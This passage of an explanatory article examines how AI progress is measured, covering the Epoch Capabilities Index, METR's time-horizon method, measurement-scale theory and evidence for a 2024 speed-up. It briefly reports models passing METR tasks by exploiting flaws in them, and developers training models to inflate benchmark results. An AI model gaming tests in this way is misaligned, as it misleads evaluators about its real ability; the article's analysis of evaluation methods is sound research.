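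At that range, differences between developers matter. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google more on images.

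If a model is much better at some kinds of task than others, its score depends partly on which tests it took. A model that is excellent at coding and mediocre elsewhere will look too strong if most of its results come from coding tests, and a specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field. Developers can also publish only their flattering results, which Epoch AI tries to offset by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It is harder to correct for developers training a model to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the index may make these models look closer to the best closed models than they are.

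Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the general one. A mathematics score of 170 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. In Lee's analysis, which of two leading models scored higher depended on the index.

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
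|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra set a new record on the general index, but a better model for writing software was already available. The frontier on the general index can therefore advance without any advance in a particular field.

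## What does the length of the tasks a model can finish tell us?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can finish by the time a skilled person would need to do them. This unit is more familiar than a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no meaning outside the index. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve puts the model's chance of success at 50%. METR's chart of these horizons against models' release dates has shaped much of the public debate about the speed of AI progress, and the *New York Times* has compared it to Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips.

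### Timing people, then models

METR starts with a collection of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A typical task is to write a particular function or to train a program that sorts data into categories. The tasks take a person anywhere from seconds to about 30 hours.

METR then pays professionals to attempt the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average, get the same instructions and tools as the models, and work as fast as they can. The blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains that they earned extra for speed or success, and that an attempt counted as a failure if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR takes the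 geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. About four people typically attempt a task. For 29% of the tasks in the current collection, METR had too few valid successes or no measurements, and used an expert's figure instead.

METR then connects each model to a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and see the results. METR fixes any problems on a small practice set, then runs the model six times on every task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the task, and correct those scores.

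Each model now has a list of successes and failures on tasks of known length. METR fits a logistic curve to them:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A stronger model has a higher α, and β is how sharply success falls each time the task length doubles. At *p* = 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same S-shaped curve, but with a difficulty estimated from the scores instead of the logarithm of human time.

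For example, a model with an α of 4.14 and a β of 0.6 has a horizon of two hours.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 32 hours | 8% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of only 24 minutes. METR publishes both figures and finds that they grow at similar rates. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort it.

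As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the fit does not use release dates, so any exponential trend comes from the results (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

### What a two-hour horizon means

The time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people, though many read it as how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need much less than two hours. The model in the table fails about a quarter of the tasks that take a person half an hour and still finishes some that take a full day, so Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which republishes the figures, is wrong to describe the horizon as the longest task a model can complete.

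A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, and a model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of model-task pairs, all the runs had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Trying again therefore helps less than it would if each attempt had an independent 50% chance. Three independent attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time, but if a third of the tasks are beyond the model, it can't finish more than two-thirds of them, however many attempts it gets.

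The tasks also have to be single pieces of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. One reason to focus on length, according to METR's summary of the 2025 paper, is that models often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

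Finally, the two hours are how long the task would take a newcomer, such as a new employee or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day, especially since that employee's tasks usually involve other people and can rarely be scored automatically.

### How fast the horizon has grown

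GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of about 50 minutes. That is roughly ten and a half doublings in six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend line through the best models and found a doubling time of about seven months.

In January 2026, METR moved to different testing software and revised its tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1*, increasing the number from 170 to 228 and removing or repairing some that were confusing or easy to cheat on. It measured 14 of the original 33 models again. The others were no longer available, needed too much adaptation or had never been close to the frontier. Some of the estimates changed considerably.

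| Model | Horizon in minutes, original tasks | Horizon in minutes, revised tasks | 95% interval, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so the trend became steeper.

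| Models in the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. For models since 2024, a doubling time of 109 days means growth of about tenfold a year, and 89 days means about seventeenfold. Most of that difference comes from the choice of tasks. METR traced only a small part of the changes to the new software, and thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new collection an improvement, but had no strict rule for choosing its tasks.

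In both versions, the doubling time is also shorter for recent models than for the whole period, so progress may have sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) looks back on forecasts Cotra made in January 2026, when the evidence for a faster recent trend still seemed ambiguous. Cotra, who has since joined METR, had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year.

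### Running out of long tasks

A few weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. If horizons double every 89 days, the interval covers nearly 11 months of progress.

The interval is so wide because the model could do most of the tasks. The estimate depends on where the curve crosses 50%, which for a strong model is among the longest tasks, and there are few of those. The revised collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Cotra therefore doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

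Having few tasks had already caused problems at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task between two and four hours long, but that the original collection had only six of them. Most of the six came from cybersecurity contests, in which players look for hidden security flaws. The post suggests that Anthropic may have held back on such skills because they are dangerous, and that a developer could raise a model's horizon just by training it on similar contests.

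According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, the intervals are too wide to show a trend over short periods, though the trend over several years is clear. Each model's horizon is indeed uncertain, but the ranking of two models can be more certain than their intervals suggest. For example, the intervals of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both include the range from about 5 to 12 hours. METR calculates its intervals to show how the estimates might change with a new set of tasks, but both models attempted largely the same tasks. If those tasks were unusually easy for AI, both horizons would be too long, but Opus 4.6 could still be clearly ahead.

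In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original collection, along with more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models did worse on the new tasks that call for judgement. Besides the time horizon, Kinniment and colleagues model a second measure, the MCI.

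With the new tasks, METR could again estimate horizons for the strongest models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). This is between the January revision's estimates of 89 and 131 days. The tasks and models differ from January's, so these numbers alone can't show whether the pace of progress changed.

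Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because paying several professionals to spend a week each on the same task is expensive, and some of them would fail. The chart therefore now depends more on judgements of how long the work would take, especially for the longest tasks, which matter most for the latest models.

### Other kinds of task

METR has also estimated horizons in other fields and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If models had a horizon a hundred times shorter in one field than in software, the gap would be about 6.6 doublings. The weaker field would be nearly four years behind if both horizons doubled every seven months, and two years behind if they doubled every 3.6 months. Because both horizons would be growing at the same rate,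 the gap would never close, although progress in both fields would look equally fast on a logarithmic chart.

Growth may be slower on the work people do every day. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures published by OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of the tasks their models can do for the companies' own staff with 80% success. The estimates are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than projections from METR's chart for comparable models. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. But the projections are Naam's conversions of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR measurements, so some of the difference may come from the conversion.

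A time horizon may not be a sensible measure in some fields. METR found that the time humans need to answer a question about a video poorly predicted whether a model could answer it. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If ten-minute tasks are about as hard for a model as ten-hour ones, the fitted curve is almost flat, and a tiny improvement can move its 50% point from minutes to hours.

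The shape of the curve matters too. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming problems and compared it with a simpler formula, in which the chance of success falls exponentially with human time:

p = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. This is what we would expect if a model had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. The two methods ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. They can still disagree widely about longer tasks. With a two-hour horizon, the simpler formula gives a 6% chance of success on an eight-hour task, while the curve in the earlier example gives 23%. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, which depend on the people and problems chosen, and not as constants of the models.

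A model's horizon also depends on whether it can write out its reasoning before answering. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without this written reasoning, called a chain of thought. On a separate collection of tasks, its horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. An earlier study that used the same tasks, with data up to April 2026, had projected that models would reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. The 15-to-40-minute estimate is rough because GPT-6 Astra was close to solving this whole collection too.

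### Does difficulty rise steadily with human time?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of the January revision. They replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to follow the data:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

All 26 models share the same *f*, which converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. As human time increases, *f* can rise faster in some ranges than in others, but it cannot fall. In a fuller version, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each task's own difficulty from the models' results, and allowed for similarities between related tasks and between repeated runs.

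The conversion from human completion time to difficulty for a model was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes three minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

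To check whether the bend was just noise, Nguyen and Fithian grouped related tasks into 79 families, fitted the curves on about four-fifths of the families and predicted the results on the rest. Both spline models beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. The advantage came mostly from language models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many from around the time of GPT-4. Some of their new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest language models, all the methods gave nearly the same curves.

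This affects how to read the middle of the chart more than its latest points. Some of the growth in horizons during the GPT-4 period came from models crossing a stretch where longer tasks were barely harder. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially overall. They plotted the models' abilities directly, using α from the fuller version without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart therefore seems a good measure of general ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

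The finding matters more for the future, because the relation between time and difficulty may not stay straight beyond 30 hours. If tasks of one week and one month were equally hard for AI, a model could go from finishing one to finishing the other with very little improvement. If difficulty instead rose steeply with time, progress would seem to stall. METR's straight-line formula can't detect either pattern, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against the time it takes humans whenever researchers add longer tasks.

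### How much do errors in the human times matter?

METR's calculation treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, though it may be based on two or three people or on a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons changed much more.

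| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Intervals 14% wider |
| Assume a consistent error as large as the typical spread between people | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 |
| Take failed human attempts into account | 28% to 47% longer |

An error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction would put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes anywhere from about 2.3 to 12 hours. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, which probably makes its listed task times too short, since someone who gives up after eight hours would have needed longer to finish. Counting failed attempts would lengthen the horizons. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for professionals who already know the work, and using those professionals' times would shorten the horizons.

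The doubling time is more stable because an error that affects all the tasks equally cancels out. If every human time *t* is too long by a factor *c*, then log₂ *t* is too large by log₂ *c* for every task. The fitted curves all move sideways by the same amount, which multiplies every horizon by *c*. The ratio between any two horizons stays the same, so the doubling time does too. Changing the tasks in METR's January revision had a larger effect, cutting the doubling time for models since 2023 by about a fifth.

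Errors in the listed human times don't cancel if they grow with task length, so they distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. If METR did, those tasks would take a typical person longer than listed, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. Estimated times for long tasks could also be too high or too low. Suppose the best horizon seems to rise from one hour to 16 in a year, but the tasks listed at 16 hours really take eight. The doubling time would then appear to be three months when it is really four. Measured from GPT-2's horizon of two seconds, the same mistake would change the doubling time by only about 7%. The long trend can therefore be reliable even if the most recent doubling time, which depends mostly on estimated human times, is not.

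## Can any of these scales show acceleration at all?

The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen in nearly a straight line, while METR's time horizons, plotted in hours, have risen more and more steeply over the same few years. Yet the two charts carry much the same information, since the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted converts one measure into the other fairly well (R² of 0.85). Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that neither axis measures capability itself, so neither chart can settle whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall".

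### Order, intervals and ratios

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the quantity measured. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so twice the number means twice the quantity. Celsius is an interval scale, so a rise from 20 to 30 degrees is half as large as a rise from 100 to 120. But 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so its ratios are meaningful.

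Showing acceleration means comparing this year's gain with last year's, which requires at least an interval scale. Showing exponential growth requires a ratio scale.

A score can be on one kind of scale and the ability it is used to measure on another. A student who gets six marks out of ten has 50% more marks than one who gets four, but we can't conclude that the first student is 50% better at mathematics. As a measure of ability, the marks give only an order. Sprint times measure almost exactly what people mean by "fast", so someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional.

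Test makers created the equal intervals that make IQ look like an interval scale. In the classical method, they rank people by their test results and then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are therefore equal in points, but nobody has shown by measurement that they are equal differences in intelligence.

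Games offer a better scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies chess ratings, doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent, so strength is on a ratio scale. This scale works for chess because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at it. If one language model beats another in 99.9% of programming contests, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but that doesn't make it 1,000 times better at programming.

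### Where the index gets its spacing

The ECI uses an assumed logistic curve to turn benchmark scores into distances between models. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 1, a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two units of capability, and a rise from 88% to 98% counts as nearly two more. With a straight line instead, the second rise would count for only about a quarter as much as the first. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fitted the benchmark data as well as the logistic curve did (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), so the data don't determine the distances between models.

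Lewis thinks this choice affects the gaps between particular models more than the overall picture. The larger problem is the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, only shifted and stretched. If models improved ever more slowly, but each new benchmark separated similar models more sharply than the last, scores would still climb quickly. Researchers can distinguish this from real progress only because the formula assumes a common shape. If they let each benchmark have its own shape, the scores only rank the models.

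This worry is realistic because benchmark designers choose tasks that are neither trivial nor impossible for current or near-future models. Researchers who study schoolchildren have a similar difficulty when they join tests for different ages into one scale. Whether children seem to learn faster or slower as they grow up depends on how the researchers join the tests.

Epoch AI nevertheless describes the ECI as linear and treats a change in its slope as a sign of faster or slower progress. It doesn't claim that everything else is linear in the index. When it launched the ECI, for example, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. The formula is based on the idea that a model's accuracy should rise roughly linearly with its capability, unless a benchmark is much too easy or too hard for it. The index also rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute,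 even though the fit doesn't use compute data, which makes the scale convenient. Physicists also reached a proper temperature scale by going back and forth between theory and thermometers, whose liquids expanded at slightly different rates. But they could check their scale against fixed points such as freezing and boiling, and AI has few of those.

People's impressions of the gaps between models don't always match the scores. In one version of their index, Ho and colleagues put GPT-3 at 1.0, GPT-4 at 1.6 and GPT-5 at 2.6, which makes the second jump much larger, though many people had found the first more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second jump less noticeable, or that the sparse data on early models distorted the index. On Lewis's view, the mismatch needs less explanation, because the sizes of the gaps came from the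 modelling assumptions.

### How a scale can create acceleration

Let *x* be a model's true capability and *y* its reported score, with y = f(x) for some increasing function *f*. Capability and score both change over time. Differentiating once gives the speed of progress on the reported scale, and differentiating again gives its acceleration:

y′ = f′(x) · x′

y″ = f″(x) · (x′)² + f′(x) · x″

Here x′ is the true speed of progress and x″ is the true acceleration. If capability grows steadily, x″ is zero and the last term disappears, leaving f″(x) · (x′)². This is positive whenever *f* is convex (curves upwards), so steady progress looks like acceleration. The effect grows with the square of the speed, so steady progress that is twice as fast looks four times as curved.

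A concave *f*, which flattens out, does the reverse. If capability grew as the square of time and the score were the square root of capability, the chart would show a straight line. Anyone free to choose the scale can straighten any rising curve by labelling each level of capability with the date when models reached it. Measurements that only rank levels of capability therefore can't show acceleration, however many there are.

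### The same results, straight or explosive

Lewis compared METR's time horizons with the raw score, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, and found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of about 6 percentage points in the raw score. The table applies that rule to an imaginary series of models.

| Tasks completed | Time horizon | Gain in score | Gain in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
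| 54% | 30 minutes | – | – |
| 60% | 1 hour | 6 points | 30 minutes |
| 66% | 2 hours | 6 points | 1 hour |
| 72% | 4 hours | 6 points | 2 hours |
| 78% | 8 hours | 6 points | 4 hours |

The match is close because METR's formula defines a model's ability as the logarithm of its horizon, and when every model attempts the same tasks, the number of successes nearly determines that ability. But METR had an empirical reason to count small gains in score as doublings of the horizon. It timed people on the tasks, and those that only better models could do took people several times as long.

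Lewis suggests that this reflects how people work as much as how AI improves. The time people need may rise exponentially with a task's difficulty, and a more able person may be faster by a constant factor. A layman might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question for doctoral students in mathematics, but few would say that the students are hundreds of times better at the subject. METR also found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than outsiders at tasks taken from METR's code. On this view, the logarithm of the horizon tracks capability more closely than the horizon itself does. Lewis accepts that the numbers fit either interpretation.

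Treating hours as a literal measure of capability gives odd results, though. Lewis puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between them would be worth 426 minutes, more than the 293 minutes for all earlier progress, from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

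The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the step is only about 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But the oddity doesn't depend on one model, because a quantity that doubles every six months always gains more in the last seven months than in all earlier history. The oddity also remains if horizons are, for instance, 50 times shorter in ordinary work, because dividing every horizon by 50 leaves the relative sizes of the steps unchanged.

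A commenter on *General capability* replied that one should simply take the logarithm to make the straight lines obvious. Lewis answered that a logarithmic axis is convenient for plotting the data but doesn't establish whether capability follows the horizon or its logarithm.

The scale also affects which curve appears to fit best. METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons themselves, using METR's figures for 15 record-setting models. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so on this reading growth had already begun to level off. Its average squared error was less than a tenth of that of METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because METR chose its line to minimise a different kind of error. A curve that gives GPT-2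 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of two is wrong by a factor of ten, which is a large error in logarithms but a tiny one in minutes, so a fit to the horizons themselves depends mostly on the newest few models.

### What survives a change of scale

Some findings hold for any increasing *f*. Rank order is one of them, because a more capable model always has a higher score. But rank is a poor measure of speed, because it depends on how many releases an improvement is split into. A company that releases an improvement in a hundred small steps moves the record up by a hundred places, instead of the one place it would move if the company released the improvement all at once.

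Rank order can also change with the choice of tasks. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) gives the example of two Gemini models on FrontierMath. One solved about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest tier, while the other solved 60% and 5%. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems get.

The date when models pass a fixed threshold is also the same on every scale, because changing the scale changes the threshold's score but not when models reach it. The same is true of delays, such as the number of months open models take to match the best closed ones. But a series of such dates can't show acceleration by itself. If models pass three thresholds in January, July and October, the second gap may be shorter because progress was faster or because the last two thresholds were closer together than the first two.

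An abrupt change of speed leaves a more useful trace. Suppose that progress suddenly goes from speed *a* to speed *b* when capability is at x₀. The slope of the reported score goes from f′(x₀) · a to f′(x₀) · b. If *f* is smooth and its slope there isn't zero, f′(x₀) is the same just before and just after the change, so it cancels:

(slope after) / (slope before) = b / a

When speed suddenly doubles, the slope therefore doubles too, whether the axis shows index points, hours or the logarithm of hours. If two measures were smooth functions of the same capability, their slopes would change on the same day and by the same ratio. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024 and that of METR's time horizon by 40% in October 2024. The mismatch could be noise, since each estimate depends on few models, or the two scales may measure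 slightly different things.

A gradual speed-up leaves no such trace, because its contribution to y″ is finite and a suitably curved *f* can produce exactly the same chart. Ho and colleagues looked for a single breakpoint, but they note that real accelerations might be more continuous.

Lewis allows slightly more than a ranking, because people can sometimes compare gaps too. Most people would agree, for example, that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, capability is surely closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th power. A speed-up large enough to appear on every plausible scale would therefore be good evidence of acceleration, even if nobody could say which scale was right.

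### How data can fake a bend

The ratio of slopes is reliable only close to the bend. If capability rises steadily by one unit a year and the score doubles with each unit, comparing the month before a given date with the month after it gives a slope ratio of 1.06, close to the correct answer of 1. Comparing the year before with the year after gives a ratio of 2, even though capability grew at the same rate in both years. Ge and colleagues had only 15 record-setting models in the nearly seven years they analysed, too few to compare short periods, so the curvature of the scale distorts the ratio.

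Noise can also make steady growth look like acceleration. Ho and colleagues generated artificial benchmark results in which capability grew steadily, then searched them for an acceleration, letting the computer choose the date of the break. The search found one in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. The same method usually detected a real doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

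The timing of releases can also distort the trend, because a line fitted through individual models gives more weight to periods with many releases. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guards against this by also running its analysis on daily values, interpolated linearly between successive records.

Joining two tests end to end can create a bend even with perfect data, because f′, the slope of *f*, differs on the two sides of the join and so no longer cancels. METR's collection has this structure, with very short software tasks making up roughly the easiest quarter and longer tasks most of the rest. Lewis argues that the longer tasks should separate models more sharply, because each is a chain of steps that must all succeed. Exact-match scoring magnifies small gains on long answers in the same way. A model family improving at a constant rate would then seem to speed up when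 it reached the longer tasks, and Lewis suspects that something like this contributed to the apparent acceleration of 2024.

An oddity in METR's results suggests that the two parts don't fit together perfectly. When Lewis changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it had failed, its time horizon fell by about 25%. METR's formula uses a single slope for short and long tasks, so the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper and it crosses 50% earlier. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of choices in the analysis.

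### Units that matter in themselves

It is still possible to measure something narrower than general capability. Lizka is less concerned about measures with natural units, such as time horizons, the profits that AI agents earn, or Brier scores for forecasts. For example, the length of the software tasks a model can finish is measured in hours, and its growth can be described as exponential without any theory of intelligence.

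The value of a unit still depends on how the model is used. For an autopilot, eliminating the last fraction of a per cent of errors may matter more than all earlier improvement, whereas in the search for scientific breakthroughs even a rare success could be transformative. Measuring progress in hours has a similar limit. METR (2026) warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A model might need human help half as often, but it would probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention would take longer. Some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

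Lewis considers money the least bad measure. What customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. But economic effects arrive late and don't closely follow the other measures. While time horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats about the gain.

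Forecasts can be tested on any scale, as long as the forecaster states which one. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and compared how well each predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. Interpreting the curve that predicts best requires knowing its scale. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting, so an exponential curve there means that the horizon in hours grows faster than exponentially. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether models reach a one-week horizon by a given date.

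The S-shaped curve of Ge and colleagues can be checked in this way, although they offered it to show how fragile such forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own. An S-curve is steepest at half its ceiling. Theirs is steepest in June 2025, when the best horizons were between about one and a half and two and a half hours, so its ceiling would be three to five hours. Weeks after the paper appeared, METR estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with the bottom of the 95% interval above five. Ge and colleagues' more elaborate model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning, is harder to rule out because it stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026.

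## Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI found a sudden change in the speed of progress on two scales in 2024. Such a change shows up on any smooth scale. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reported that the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The growth rate of METR's time horizon increased later and by less. It rose by 40% in October 2024, enough to shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

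### Seventeen records

The ECI analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but used only the 17 that set a new record. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 dates for the join and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. It then compared this bent line with a single straight one, using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The milder criterion favoured the bent line by 13.5 to 1 and the stricter one by 5.7 to 1.

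These odds probably overstate the evidence for the bent line, because the computer searched for the date that fit best. A similar search by Ho and colleagues often found a break even in artificial data with a perfectly steady trend. When Epoch AI repeated its fit on resampled data, the speed-up ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold (a 90% interval), and its date ranged from March 2023 to August 2024.

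The scores that Epoch AI published with the analysis show where the bend comes from.

| Period | Record at start | Record at end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 to March 2023 | GPT-3.5, 118.6 | GPT-4, 125.8 | 7 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4, 125.8 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.3 | 1 |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.3 | o3, 146.8 | 19 |
| April to November 2025 | o3, 146.8 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | 12 |

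The record score hardly rose in the year after GPT-4, then rose faster than in any other period in the table. GPT-4's score is very uncertain, with an interval from 115 to 133, but changing it would only change how the gain is divided between the first two rows. Together those rows show a gain of 8.6 points in 25 months, less than half the gain in the next 12 months.

Epoch AI writes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the whole range of likely dates for the ECI's bend. Part of the gap may come from the method, which fits two lines that have to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth, the best fit would put the join earlier. At the slopes Epoch AI found, a three-point jump in September would move the join back to April. The record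 rose by 4.1 points between late May and September, but it would have risen by 2.5 at the old pace. Models without reasoning also contributed, as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had raised the record to five points above GPT-4 Turbo's score by late May.

### Testing the bend by prediction

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI judged curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, because a curve with more parameters can always fit past data more closely. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2. It built the last two from results on individual questions, using item response theory.

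Eight curves competed on each measure, with *t* standing for time and *y* for the score.

| Curve | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Broken line | at most one bend, if the data justify it |
| Logarithmic speed-up | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
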